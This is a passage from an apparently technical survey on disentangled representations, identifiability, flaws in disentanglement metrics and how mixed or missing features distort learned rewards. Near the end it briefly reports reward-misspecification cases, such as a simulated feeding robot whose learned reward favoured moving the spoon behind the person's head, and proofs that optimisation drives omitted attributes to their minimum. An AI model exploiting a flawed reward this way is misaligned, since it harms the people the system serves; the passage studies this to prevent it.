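| 8.4, 8.4 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0, 1.41 | 5.0, 9.2 |

Only the height differs between the two rows, but both new features change.

Converting the features to bell curves before rotating them, and back afterwards, keeps their distribution the same. Two independent standard normal variables form a round cloud when plotted against each other, and a round cloud looks the same after any rotation. The new features therefore fill the square as evenly as distance and height do. The plain sum and difference of distance and height would fill a diamond instead, so a learner that assumes an evenly filled square could rule them out. Any rotation angle works except multiples of 90 degrees, which only swap or flip the features, so there are infinitely many of these mixtures.

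Two programs could generate pictures of the cup. One picks a distance and a height at random and renders the scene. The other picks values of the new features at random, converts them back to a distance and a height, and then renders the scene. Features that are disentangled with respect to one program's variables are entangled with respect to the other's. But because both programs produce any given picture equally often, no collection of pictures can show which program made it. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with ordinary classification, where even a nearest-neighbour method approaches the right answer as the labelled data grow.

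A similar result came earlier in independent component analysis (ICA), which studies how to recover independent signals from mixtures of them. ICA can recover non-Gaussian signals from a linear mixture, but Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that recovery is in general impossible when the mixing is nonlinear. Locatello and colleagues consider their theorem new because it explicitly constructs variables that are completely entangled with the true factors.

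### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem rules out a method that would succeed on every possible data set, but a trained network may still learn the true factors on some. Real scenes have structure, and a network's architecture or training penalty may happen to favour the true factors over mixtures of them, a preference called an inductive bias. Locatello and colleagues stress that the data must also be of a kind for which the favoured solution is the right one. Researchers cannot confirm that this condition holds from unlabelled data alone.

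The proof assumes that the factors are independent, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also assumes that the factors are continuous, so it doesn't cover the earlier example of the cup with four distances and four heights. The ambiguity there is simpler because all 16 positions are equally likely, so any reshuffling of them leaves the distribution unchanged. The theorem applies to a learner that sees only separate pictures. Video, labels and known relations between pictures can provide more information.

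### Fourteen thousand trained models

The same researchers tested how well the existing methods' biases worked in practice. Their 2019 paper reported on more than 12,000 models and seven data sets, and the 2020 version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended this to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets. The 2020 version covered six variants of the variational autoencoder, each with six strengths of the penalty meant to encourage disentanglement and 50 random seeds, which control the chance elements of training.

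On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. A run with a lucky seed and a poor penalty strength often beat one with an unlucky seed and a good penalty strength.

Developers could tolerate this if they could recognise the lucky runs, but the researchers found no reliable way to do so without labels. Quantities available during training, such as the reconstruction error, had no consistent relationship with the disentanglement scores. Settings that worked well on one data set helped little on another. They did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59.6% of trials when the disentanglement metric stayed the same, and in 52.7% when the metric changed too.

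Most of the penalties are meant to make the features statistically independent, but they did not work as intended. A variational autoencoder gives each feature a mean and a spread for every picture, and training samples a value from the distribution they define. Users normally take the mean as the feature. For several methods, stronger penalties made the sampled values less correlated but the means more correlated. Independence would not have been enough to identify the true factors, because the mixed features in the theorem are just as independent.

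The researchers also checked whether disentangled features make later learning more efficient. They trained classifiers to predict the factors from the features, and divided the accuracy reached with 100 examples by the accuracy reached with 10,000. Features with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio. The researchers didn't test interpretability, which they name as one area where disentanglement may still be useful.

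These were small convolutional networks with ten features each, trained mostly on synthetic images. The percentages may not carry over to the much larger models in use now, but the theorem holds for a network of any size.

### Information that restores identifiability

One remedy is to pair each observation with an auxiliary variable, such as the time, that affects how the factors are distributed. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) proved in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* that this can make the factors identifiable. Khemakhem and colleagues extended the idea to variational autoencoders.

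Suppose the pictures of the cup come from several kitchens, and the developer knows which kitchen each picture came from. Within each kitchen, distance and height are independent and follow bell curves. If the kitchens differ in how widely these factors vary, the positions in a typical kitchen form an ellipse aligned with the distance and height axes. Rotating the features tilts the ellipse, so the mixed features are correlated within that kitchen, which reveals the mixing. But if the kitchens differ only in their average distance and height, the positions in each kitchen form a round cloud once the factors are on a common scale. Rotation moves the cloud's centre but leaves it round, so the features can stay mixed. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that this exception is unavoidable.

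Their main theorem requires nk + 1 suitably different values of the auxiliary variable, where n is the number of factors and k is the number of adjustable quantities in each factor's distribution. With two factors whose averages and spreads both change, it requires five kitchens. In simulations with five factors and 40 recorded segments, the features their method learned had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true factors, while three ordinary autoencoders failed to recover those factors.

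The proof applies to continuous observations. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew a claim about discrete observations, such as text, after finding an error. There is also little guidance on how much data is enough. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that both auxiliary-variable results hold only as the sample size tends to infinity.

Pairs of related pictures can also work. If only the cup's distance or only its height changes between two video frames, separate features change one at a time, while mixed features change together. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proves that a learner needs to know only how many factors change in each pair, not which ones. With unlimited pairs and enough variety in which factors stay fixed, the learner can identify the features, except for their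 order and a separate nonlinear change to each one. For the cup, enough variety means that distance stays fixed in some pairs and height in others.

The number of changed factors is usually unknown too, so their training method estimates it. For each pair, it measures how much every feature differs and sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest differences. Features that differ by less than the threshold count as unchanged, and the method averages their values across the two pictures. On five data sets, the resulting models were better disentangled than models trained on single pictures, and the researchers could pick good ones by their reconstruction error, without labels. But they had built the pairs from known factors, and in real video the lighting may change along with the cup.

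According to *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019), pairs known to share a factor guarantee consistency, meaning that the feature stays fixed when its factor does. Pairs known to differ in a particular factor guarantee restrictiveness, meaning that changing the factor changes no other feature.

A more direct remedy is to label some examples. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained more than 52,000 models and found that 100 labelled examples, at most 0.5% of a data set, were enough to pick out well-disentangled ones using MIG or DCI. Also using the labels in training gave better results. Selection still worked when the label values were rounded to five levels, when a tenth of them were replaced at random, or when only two factors were labelled. The researchers advise labelling many factors coarsely rather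 than a few precisely. The impossibility theorem does not apply here, because the learner observes the factors. A person who demonstrates a feature to a robot also provides information that pictures alone lack.

Labels are also needed to give the features names. Even perfectly separated features arrive in an unknown order, each possibly stretched or bent, so someone has to work out which one is the height and how to convert it to metres. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, do this with a regression that predicts each concept from all the features while a penalty pushes it to rely on one. They prove that a number of labelled examples n is sufficient if

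n ≥ 64c²σ²(p + √(8p·log(d/δ)) + 8·log(d/δ)) / E².

Here σ is the noise in the labels, p the number of terms used to convert each feature, d the number of concepts, E the error allowed in the fitted coefficients and δ the accepted chance of failure. The constant c grows with the correlation between features. Because d appears only inside a logarithm, adding concepts requires few extra labels. However, the proof assumes that an earlier method has already separated the features perfectly, and that correlations between different features stay below about 0.07.

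The regression also worked in tests that broke these assumptions. On rendered images, using features learned by Khemakhem and colleagues' method, the linear version matched 45% of concepts to the wrong feature with 10 labels, 24% with 20 and essentially none with 100. But a correctly matched feature can still be a poor measure of its concept. The converted features explained 43% of the variance in the true values with 100 labels and 48% with 10,000. A neural network explained 74% with 10,000 labels.

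### Why preferences do not settle it either

Reward learning adds people's comparisons to the data, and these might seem to supply the missing labels. But a comparison reveals only which of two total rewards is larger, and many sets of features give the same totals. For any invertible matrix A,

w·φ = (A⁻ᵀw)·(Aφ),

because wᵀφ = wᵀA⁻¹Aφ. The matrix A mixes the features, and A⁻ᵀ, the transpose of its inverse, adjusts the weights to compensate. For the cup's sum and difference features, A has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and A⁻ᵀ turns the weights 2 and −1 into the familiar 0.5 and 1.5.

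The clear and the mixed features therefore fit the training data and predict new comparisons equally well, however many people answer. Lachapelle and colleagues prove more generally that, for models fitted by maximum likelihood, as Bradley–Terry rewards are, any invertible linear mix of the features leads to the same predictions. Unlike the impossibility theorem, this result needs no assumption about how the factors are distributed.

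In the extreme case, one feature is the reward itself, 2z₁ − z₂, with a weight of 1, and the other is the height, with a weight of 0. These features predict preferences perfectly, but a reader cannot learn from the weights what increases the reward.

This ambiguity also affects language models. Lachapelle and colleagues cite earlier work showing that many common networks, including language models that predict text one token at a time, learn features that are determined only up to a linear mix. Fitting a weighted sum of these features to preferences does not unmix them.

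### Sparse weights and many users

Developers often add a penalty on the size of the weights, which can separate versions that fit equally well, but it does not always favour the clear features. Suppose the sum and difference are each divided by √2, so that they vary as much as distance and height do. The mixed weights become 0.71 and 2.12. A ridge penalty, which adds up the squared weights, is 5 for both versions. A lasso penalty, which adds up their absolute sizes, is 3 for the separate features and 2.83 for the mixed ones, so it slightly favours the mixture. It would fall to 2.24 if a single feature accounted for the whole reward.

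Sparsity helps more when a user cares about only a few factors. For someone who cares only about distance, the weights are 2 and 0 with separate features, but 1 and 1 with the plain sum and difference. In a simulation by Lachapelle and colleagues, a lasso on disentangled features predicted new data best when only 5% of the features mattered and there were few examples. With more examples, all the methods they compared performed similarly.

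A single feature that carries one user's whole reward is little use to someone who wants something else. This suggests training on many people who share the same features, as Barreto and colleagues do. Sharing alone does not determine the features, because one matrix A can mix them for everybody while A⁻ᵀ adjusts each person's weights, without changing anyone's reward. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that sharing and sparsity together can determine the features for a collection of prediction tasks, and each user's reward can serve as a task. If the weights vary enough from task to task, the features are determined up to a linear mix. If training also allows each task no more nonzero weights than it truly has, they are determined up to order and scale.

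The proof assumes infinitely many tasks, and real groups of users could easily break some of its other conditions. Among people who care about the same factors, the weights must vary freely. If everyone who cares about both distance and height wants them in the ratio 2 to −1, a single feature for 2z₁ − z₂ can represent all their preferences with one weight instead of two. For every factor, the users who ignore it must also, between them, care about all the others. In the cup example, some users must care only about distance and others only about height.

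A factor that everybody cares about breaks this last condition. If every user cares about distance, the height feature can become height plus distance without making anyone's weights less sparse. For example, if z₁ is distance and z₂ is height, 2z₁ − z₂ is the same as 3z₁ − (z₂ + z₁), and both have two weights. In a reward for a chatbot, helpfulness may well be such a factor, and a feature for tone could include some of it without any user's choices revealing this. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that some groups of factors stay entangled when this condition fails.

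They tested the approach on images of simple 3D shapes, with random sparse weights generating the label for each task. Training with a lasso penalty recovered the factors well at some penalty strengths, even when the factors were strongly correlated. Training with a ridge penalty and then applying linear ICA did much worse with correlated factors, because ICA assumes independence. The researchers left open how to choose a suitable lasso penalty strength without knowing the factors. They point out that held-out accuracy, the usual basis for choosing, is uninformative here because mixed features can predict just as well.

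## When disentanglement scores mislead

Researchers use disentanglement scores to tell mixed features from separate ones. But mixed features, incomplete sets of features and even random numbers can get high scores, while perfectly separate features can get low ones.

### How far the metrics agree

Metrics that measure the same property should rank models in the same order. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* compared how the metrics ranked its trained models. Most metrics' rankings were strongly correlated on dSprites, a set of pictures of simple shapes, and on two of its variants, but mildly correlated on the other data sets. The most strongly correlated pairs were BetaVAE with FactorVAE, and MIG with DCI disentanglement. The modularity score was the outlier, and its correlation with the other scores varied widely depending on how the researchers estimated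 the relationship between features and factors.

MIG measures compactness and DCI disentanglement measures modularity, but the two metrics can still agree. The trained models tended to have either one feature per factor, which is high on both properties, or many features tangled up with many factors, which is low on both.

MIG and DCI disentanglement scores can rank the same models in opposite orders. Two models trained on pictures of coloured 3D shapes looked about equally disentangled when the researchers varied one feature at a time. The first had a MIG of 0.66 and the second 0.33, but their DCI disentanglement scores were 0.77 and 0.94.

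Carbonneau and colleagues trained 36 versions of a β-VAE on each of two image data sets and ranked them with every metric. Some pairs of metrics agreed only weakly, and some gave nearly opposite rankings, so the choice of metric could change which model a developer selected.

To find out which scores were wrong, they then skipped training and computed features directly from eight known factors. When the features were pure noise, DCI with a lasso still gave them more than 0.3 for both disentanglement and completeness. The few weights that the lasso leaves nonzero by chance look like a clean match between features and factors. The BetaVAE score was perfect for features that each blended two factors equally, because its classifier could identify each factor from a distinctive pair of features. Some other metrics gave these features zero and so could not distinguish a blend of two factors from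 a blend of all eight.

### Four requirements for a score

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to research on identifiability, where the usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Researchers calculate the correlation between every feature and every factor, ignoring the sign. They then pair features with factors, using each at most once, to make the total correlation as large as possible. MCC is the average correlation across the pairs. It is 1 for the separate cup features and 0.71 for the sum and difference, if distance and height vary independently and equally widely.

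Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 25 used MCC, 9 used R² and 2 used DCI. R² is the share of variation in the factors that a regression on the features can explain. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) still uses MCC to compare a new method with five earlier ones.

Joshi and colleagues also computed their features directly from known factors, usually five factors and 1,000 samples, so any wrong score was the metric's fault and not the result of poor training. Some features were rescaled or bent versions of single factors, and others were linear mixtures. Some sets left factors out, while others included copies, extra mixtures or several partial codes for the same factor. One set consisted of random numbers. A good score, in their view, should meet four requirements:

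1. It depends on the features and not on how strongly the factors are correlated.
2. It is perfect if the features recover everything that varies independently, and lower if they miss any of it.
3. It stays the same when extra features leave the factors as recoverable as before.
4. It is close to zero for features that have nothing to do with the factors.

No metric they tested met all four, and MCC met none.

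### Correlated factors

Suppose that people usually lift the cup higher as they move it away from the laptop, so distance and height are correlated. Take two mixed features, distance plus half the height and height plus half the distance. In a formula that Joshi and colleagues derive, the correlation between each feature and its main factor is

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ),

where ρ is the correlation between the factors and ε is the amount of the other factor in the mixture, here 0.5. The table compares these features with the sum and difference.

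| Correlation of distance and height | MCC, each feature mainly one factor | MCC, sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

The features in the middle column are equally mixed in every row, but their MCC approaches 1. Expressing the reward 2z₁ − z₂ with these features requires weights of 3.33 and −2.67. A reader who took the features for distance and height would think that height counts 80% as much as distance, when it counts 50% as much.

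MCC rises because distance and height become nearly the same quantity, so a feature that mixes them correlates strongly with both. The sum and difference are an exception, because the difference cancels what the two factors share. Joshi and colleagues' derivation concerns mixtures like those in the middle column. In their experiments with random mixtures, MCC reached 0.97.

Correlation can also lower the score of features that are perfectly separate. Suppose the cup is either near or far and either low or high, and 90% of the time near goes with low and far with high. The distance feature then carries 0.53 bits of information about height. MIG subtracts this from the 1 bit that the height feature carries, so the score is 0.47 instead of 1. In Joshi and colleagues' tests with five or more factors, MIG for perfectly separate features fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation rose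 from 0 to 0.99.

DCI disentanglement distinguished separate features from mixed ones when factors were correlated, but it fell almost to zero even when mixing was moderate. The score is therefore a poor measure of how badly the features are mixed.

Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors because it hardly depends on the correlation. But R², like explicitness, does not detect mixing, since it is 1 for both the mixed cup and the separate cup.

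### Missing and redundant factors

MCC averages only over the pairs it can form, so a representation that has one perfect feature and misses nine other factors still gets an MCC of 1. Its R² is about 0.1, because the regression can explain only one factor in ten.

The paper is inconsistent about DCI disentanglement. In its summary chart and a proof in the appendix, the score stays perfect when nine of ten factors are missing, but in the main experiment it declines steadily. The choice of predictor may explain the difference. The proof assumes that features get no importance for a factor they cannot predict, which is roughly how a lasso behaves. Standard tree-based importances add up to 1 for every factor, even an unpredictable one, so the remaining features appear important for several factors, which lowers the score. Either way, DCI's informativeness score is the better test for missing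 factors.

Learned features can sometimes omit a factor without losing information. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a current I flowing through a resistor. An experimenter might list four factors: temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. But temperature determines resistance through R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)), and Ohm's law gives V = IR. Only two of the four can vary freely, so features for temperature and current contain all the information.

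In tests with ten factors, R² and DCI disentanglement stayed near 1 when the missing factor depended on one other factor, as resistance does. When it depended on two others, as voltage does, every metric penalized the omission except MCC, which never penalizes omissions. Joshi and colleagues add that whether to describe the circuit with two quantities or four depends on the task and cannot be determined from the features alone.

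This matters when the reward is linear in the features. Someone who wants to penalise high voltage needs a voltage feature, because voltage is a product and no weighted sum of temperature and current equals it. A representation can therefore meet the second requirement and still be unable to express the reward.

### Surplus features

Extra features affect the metrics differently. For linear mixtures of five factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with one and a half times as many features as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many, even though every feature was still a mixture. This is probably because a few of the 50 random mixtures happen to consist mostly of one factor, and the predictor can concentrate on those. Cao, Nai and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* that DCI favours large representations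 because boosted trees rely on few features.

MCC can instead be too low when several features together encode one factor. If a sine and a cosine encode an angle, for example, MCC pairs the angle with only one of them. MCC was about 0.85 with two features per factor and fell to about 0.65 with ten, although the factors remained fully recoverable. DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1.

Joshi and colleagues describe R² as robust to surplus features in their summary, but their detailed results show that it drops sharply when the features transform the factors nonlinearly and the extra features mix them nonlinearly. The only surplus features that left all the main metrics unchanged were rescaled copies of single factors.

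Cao and colleagues found that a randomly initialised network with 1,000 features scored 61.4% on FactorVAE for dSprites, close to the scores of many trained models with ten features. With so many features, a classifier can find some that happen to respond to each factor. MIG and SAP are biased against large feature sets, since it is harder for one feature to stand out among a thousand.

### Small samples

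With few samples, random features correlate with the factors by chance, and MCC selects the strongest of these correlations. For m random features and n samples, Joshi and colleagues estimate that MCC will be at least roughly √(2 ln m / n). The table gives their results for equal numbers of features and factors.

| Features divided by samples | Estimate | MCC observed for random features |
|---|---|---|
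| 0.1 | 0.21 | about 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | about 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | about 0.95 |

DCI disentanglement also rose somewhat for random features, but R² stayed near zero because it measures prediction on samples that were not used to fit the regression.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the ratio of features to samples determines the inflation, and they call MCC unreliable when the ratio exceeds about 0.1. However, their formula implies that the absolute number of samples matters too. The estimates in the table are for 10 features, so the 0.83 appears to come from about 20 samples. With 2,048 features and 4,096 samples, the ratio is again 0.5, but the formula gives 0.06. For one of their practical examples, a language model with 4,096 internal features and a few hundred samples, the formula gives about 0.2, which is far below 0.83 but still large enough to distort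 a comparison between two models.

### Why reward data invite these failures

None of these experiments used reward data, but the same conditions tend to occur together in reward learning. The factors are often correlated. A correct chatbot answer is usually also helpful, and a thorough one is usually long. People demonstrating a task to a robot also create correlations if, for instance, they always lift the cup while moving it away from the laptop. A feature that blends helpfulness with correctness could therefore get a high MCC.

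Labels are scarce because someone has to judge how helpful or correct each answer is, but there are many features, especially when they come from a large language model. Joshi and colleagues point out that, in work with sparse autoencoders, features typically far outnumber both the factors and the samples. Developers might then face correlation, surplus features and small samples at once, and some of these raise a score while others lower it.

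### Proposed repairs

Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, propose two scores for correlated factors. A distance feature may carry information about height, as long as it does so only because distance itself predicts height. For features and factors with discrete values, the scores are

minimality = I(φᵢ; zⱼ) / H(φᵢ),

sufficiency = I(φᵢ; zⱼ) / H(zⱼ).

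Minimality is the share of a feature's information that concerns a given factor, and sufficiency is the share of the factor's information that the feature captures. Overall minimality uses the best factor for each feature, and overall sufficiency uses the best feature for each factor.

Separate features for the cup's distance and height score 1 on both minimality and sufficiency, however strongly distance and height are correlated. In the earlier example with four independent distances and heights, features that encode their sum and difference score 0.25 for minimality and 0.33 for sufficiency. Duplicating the distance feature leaves both scores at 1, while omitting the height feature lowers sufficiency to 0.5. These last two representations had the same MIG score.

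Almudévar and Ortega also tested 36 trained networks on each of three image data sets. They measured how accurately a predictor could recover a factor from a single feature after training on 1,000 examples. Most metrics predicted this accuracy reasonably well when the factors were independent, but much less well as dependence increased. Sufficiency predicted it well throughout.

Like MIG, these scores require labelled factors and binned values, and the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in a factor or feature. Researchers also disagree about how a score should treat correlated factors. Almudévar and Ortega want the score of a mixed feature to rise as the factors become more correlated, because the other factors in the mixture then add less new information. This violates Joshi and colleagues' first requirement. If height always equalled distance, the feature "distance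 plus half the height" would score perfectly. For reward design, the first requirement seems better, since a user who changes a weight needs to know how the feature will behave when distance and height stop changing together.

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023) point out in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* that most metrics choose the best feature for each factor separately, so they can assign the same feature to several factors. In one of their examples, one feature predicts both the colour and the shape of an object with 75% accuracy, and a second feature is noise. If the second feature improves until it predicts shape with 70% accuracy, the representation is closer to having one feature for each factor, but the MIG, DCI and SAP scores all fall. They therefore match features to factors one to one, as MCC does.

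The other problem is information that only several features together carry, as in the exclusive-or example. Mahon and colleagues propose two scores for each factor. Single-neuron classification is the accuracy of predicting the factor from its matched feature alone, adjusted for guessing. Neuron knockout is the accuracy that a small neural network loses when it has to do without that feature:

knockout = accuracy with all features − accuracy without the matched feature.

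For a β-VAE trained on pictures of 3D shapes, a network using all the features predicted the factors with 99.8% accuracy. Single-neuron classification gave only 19.9%, and removing the matched feature lowered accuracy by just 8 percentage points. Most of the information about each factor was therefore also available in other features.

They also withheld certain combinations of shape and size during training and tested whether classifiers could recognise them later. Across three data sets, the classifiers' success correlated at 0.85 with single-neuron classification and 0.72 with knockout, compared with 0.57 for MIG and 0.46 for DCI disentanglement. Most models did no better than chance on two of the data sets, so the correlations depend largely on the third.

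Knockout requires extra neural networks for every factor. The knockout and single-neuron classification scores both assume that each factor should have a single feature. If the cup representation contains distance twice, removing one copy doesn't reduce accuracy, so the knockout score for distance is zero. A sine and cosine pair would also score badly on single-neuron classification.

Cao and colleagues propose a score called MED for large representations. It divides each feature's mutual information with a factor by that factor's total over all features, then applies DCI's entropy formula. On a network with 1,000 features, MED took less than 20 seconds, while DCI with boosted trees took more than 14 hours. MED is faster because it compares one feature with one factor at a time, but this also makes it miss exclusive-or codes. It also gives separate features lower scores when their factors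 are correlated.

Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, avoid bins by training a small neural network to estimate mutual information. They divide each feature's information about a factor by the information in all the features together, then compare the largest value with the rest. The score then depends on how the estimator is trained instead of how the bins are chosen.

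### Checks before trusting a score

Joshi and colleagues advise also computing every score for random features, with the same numbers of features, samples and factors. An MCC of 0.85 is weak evidence of disentanglement if random features get 0.83. An untrained network of the same size is another useful baseline, because even its features respond to the input, as the FactorVAE result of 61.4% shows. Comparisons between two trained models are safest when both have the same number of features.

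Correlated factors require a different control. The developer can score the labelled factors as if they were learned features, then mix half of another factor into each one and score them again. If the mixed factors score almost as well, the metric cannot detect that kind of mixing in this data set. If the pure factors score poorly, a low score for the learned features is not evidence that they are mixed.

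A separate R² for each factor, measured on new samples, shows whether any factor is missing. Knockout then shows whether other features also encode a factor, though the developer has to check for harmless copies before interpreting a low result. *A Sober Look* recommends calculating DCI from both tree importances and mutual information, since the choice between them can change which model ranks first.

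Carbonneau and colleagues recommend repeating the whole calculation several times and reporting the spread. This matters most when there are few labels. In *A Sober Look*, two runs of the same metric gave similar rankings with 10,000 labelled examples, but the rankings were much less stable with 100.

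## How a flawed feature distorts a reward

Disentanglement scores compare features with factors without using the reward's weights, so a representation gets the same score whether a user relies heavily on its worst feature or ignores it.

### The error in the resulting reward

Suppose that each feature has the name of one factor and that a user trusts the names. The user wants the reward w·z, so they enter the weights w. If the features are actually mixtures of the factors, φ = Mz, the user gets the reward wᵀMz instead. The matrix M describes the mixing. If every name were right, M would be the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formulas that follow are an original derivation and do not come from the literature. The difference between the reward the user gets and the reward they want is

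error = wᵀMz − wᵀz = wᵀ(M − I)z.

An error that is the same for every option changes no choice, so what matters is how much the error varies. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the factors, which records how widely each factor varies and how far they vary together. Then

variance of the error = wᵀ(M − I)Σ(M − I)ᵀw.

In the cup example, suppose distance and height are independent, each with a variance of 1. The feature named "height" is correct, but the feature named "distance" is actually distance plus half the height, so M has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1). A user who cares only about distance enters the weights 1 and 0 and gets the reward z₁ + 0.5z₂. The error is half the height, and its variance is 0.5² = 0.25. A user who cares only about height enters 0 and 1 and gets z₂, with no error. Both users have the same features, so every disentanglement score is the same for both, including an MCC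 of 0.95.

The usual cup reward, 2z₁ − z₂, fares worse. Entering 2 and −1 gives 2(z₁ + 0.5z₂) − z₂ = 2z₁, so the penalty on height disappears, although the height feature is perfect and has the weight the user intended. Weights of 2 and −2 would restore the intended reward. An algorithm that fits weights to preferences could find them, because it can compensate for linear mixing, but a person couldn't infer them from the feature names.

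The table shows what this user gets from features with other flaws.

| Flaw | Reward from entering 2 and −1 | Variance of the error | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2z₁ − z₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Distance" includes half the height | 2z₁ | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| No height feature | 2z₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Height feature ten times too small | 2z₁ − 0.1z₂ | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| Height feature has the wrong sign | 2z₁ + z₂ | 4 | 1 | 1 |

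The flaw with the largest error gets perfect scores. It makes the robot lift the cup when the user wants it low.

### The weight on a flawed feature

DCI's overall disentanglement score weights each feature by how much it helps to predict the factors, which may differ from its weight in the reward. A feature that barely affects the DCI average may therefore dominate the reward. DCI's separate score for each feature is more useful, because a user can check whether the features with large reward weights are badly mixed. No standard disentanglement score makes this comparison automatically.

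Research on reward learning has scores for the weights, but these have the opposite gap. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, review how researchers evaluate robots that learn a user's reward. One common measure is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned weights w′ and the user's true weights w:

alignment = (w′ · w) / (‖w′‖ ‖w‖).

Alignment is 1 in every two-feature row of the table because the user entered exactly the weights they wanted, and alignment is calculated as if the features were right.

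Duplicated features cause a related problem. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives the example of a car whose reward penalizes both collisions and repair costs. Someone could choose each weight sensibly on its own and still penalize the same damage twice. Scores for compactness, such as MIG, can reveal this overlap.

### Factors with no feature

When height has no feature, as in the table's third row, the missing term −z₂ is the whole error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* notes that leaving something out of a reward "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. A car rewarded for progress but not for passenger comfort may accelerate and brake harshly.

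Indifference does not always cause harm. A robot with no height feature has no reason to lift the cup unless lifting helps move it away from the laptop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the case where everything people care about competes for the same limited resources. They prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the reward includes.

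Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but reward only two of these attributes. Whichever two they choose, total utility rises at first, then levels off and drops below its starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an attribute left out of the reward can fall far enough and if pushing any attribute to an extreme eventually lowers total utility.

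R² and DCI's informativeness score reveal a missing feature only if the factor it represents is on the experimenter's list. When Carbonneau and colleagues left factors unlabelled, most metrics other than the modularity score stayed at their maximum for a perfect representation. This is reasonable for judging the measured features, but it means a perfect score provides no evidence about unlisted factors.

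The table also shows that R² does not track how distorted the reward is. Mixing half the height into "distance" and having no height feature both produce the reward 2z₁, but R² is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

### Units and signs

Identifiability research treats changes of scale and sign as harmless. In the circuit example of Joshi and colleagues, a representation might contain twice the temperature, minus the resistance, half the current and three times the voltage. They count this as perfect recovery and hold that every metric should score it 1. But a user who gives each of the four named features a weight of 1 gets a reward that weights the actual quantities by 2, −1, 0.5 and 3.

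No disentanglement score is meant to detect this. DCI's informativeness score misses it too, because the predictor learns to convert the feature's values into the named quantity when it is fitted. A developer can instead compare each feature's raw value with the named quantity in its stated units, without fitting a predictor.

The variance formula counts errors of scale, including harmless ones. For example, doubling every feature doesn't change the best behaviour, but the formula gives an error as large as the reward itself. It is therefore sensible to put rewards on a common overall scale before comparing them.

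### Factors that vary only in use

The covariance matrix Σ describes a particular set of data. If the cup's height never changes during training, height has zero variance, and the formula gives no error for the user who cares only about distance. Once the height varies, the same features and weights produce the error variance of 0.25.

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to reach a target while avoiding grass and lava. The designer writes a reward that works well in a training world without lava, but the robot then has to act in a world that contains it. The paper proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training world, and be cautious about anything this evidence leaves uncertain.

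Scores computed on the training data cannot detect a flaw in how features respond to a factor that is constant in that data. MIG is undefined because it divides by the factor's entropy, which is zero for a constant. R² is also undefined because there is no variation to explain.

A change in how factors vary together can have a similar effect. Suppose that each cup feature includes half of the other factor, and the user again enters 2 and −1. The variance of the error is 1.25 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between distance and height. It rises from 0.35 when the correlation is 0.9 to 1.25 when the factors are independent. For a user who wants 2z₁ + z₂, the variance is 1.25 + ρ, so a positive correlation makes the error larger.

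Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found this kind of flaw in a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. The reward should have depended on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the learned reward used the signed difference in position, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The spoon approached from the front in most training movements, and there the two quantities agree. The signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves behind the head, so the learned reward favoured moving the spoon there over feeding the person.

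A new layout can change how well a reward works, even when the factors are familiar. Wilde and Alonso-Mora measured relative reward, the user's reward for the robot's chosen path divided by their reward for the best path. They tested three robot planning problems, using randomly generated weights as stand-ins for learned ones. The correlation between relative reward in one layout and in another averaged 0.44 for a navigating robot, 0.48 for a simulated car and 0.80 for an arm serving drinks. They also proved that weights can do almost perfectly in training and arbitrarily badly in a test.

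### Optimization that seeks out the error

The variance is an average over data, but training pushes a system towards whatever scores highest. The resulting loss is called regret:

regret = wanted reward of the best behaviour − wanted reward of the behaviour chosen.

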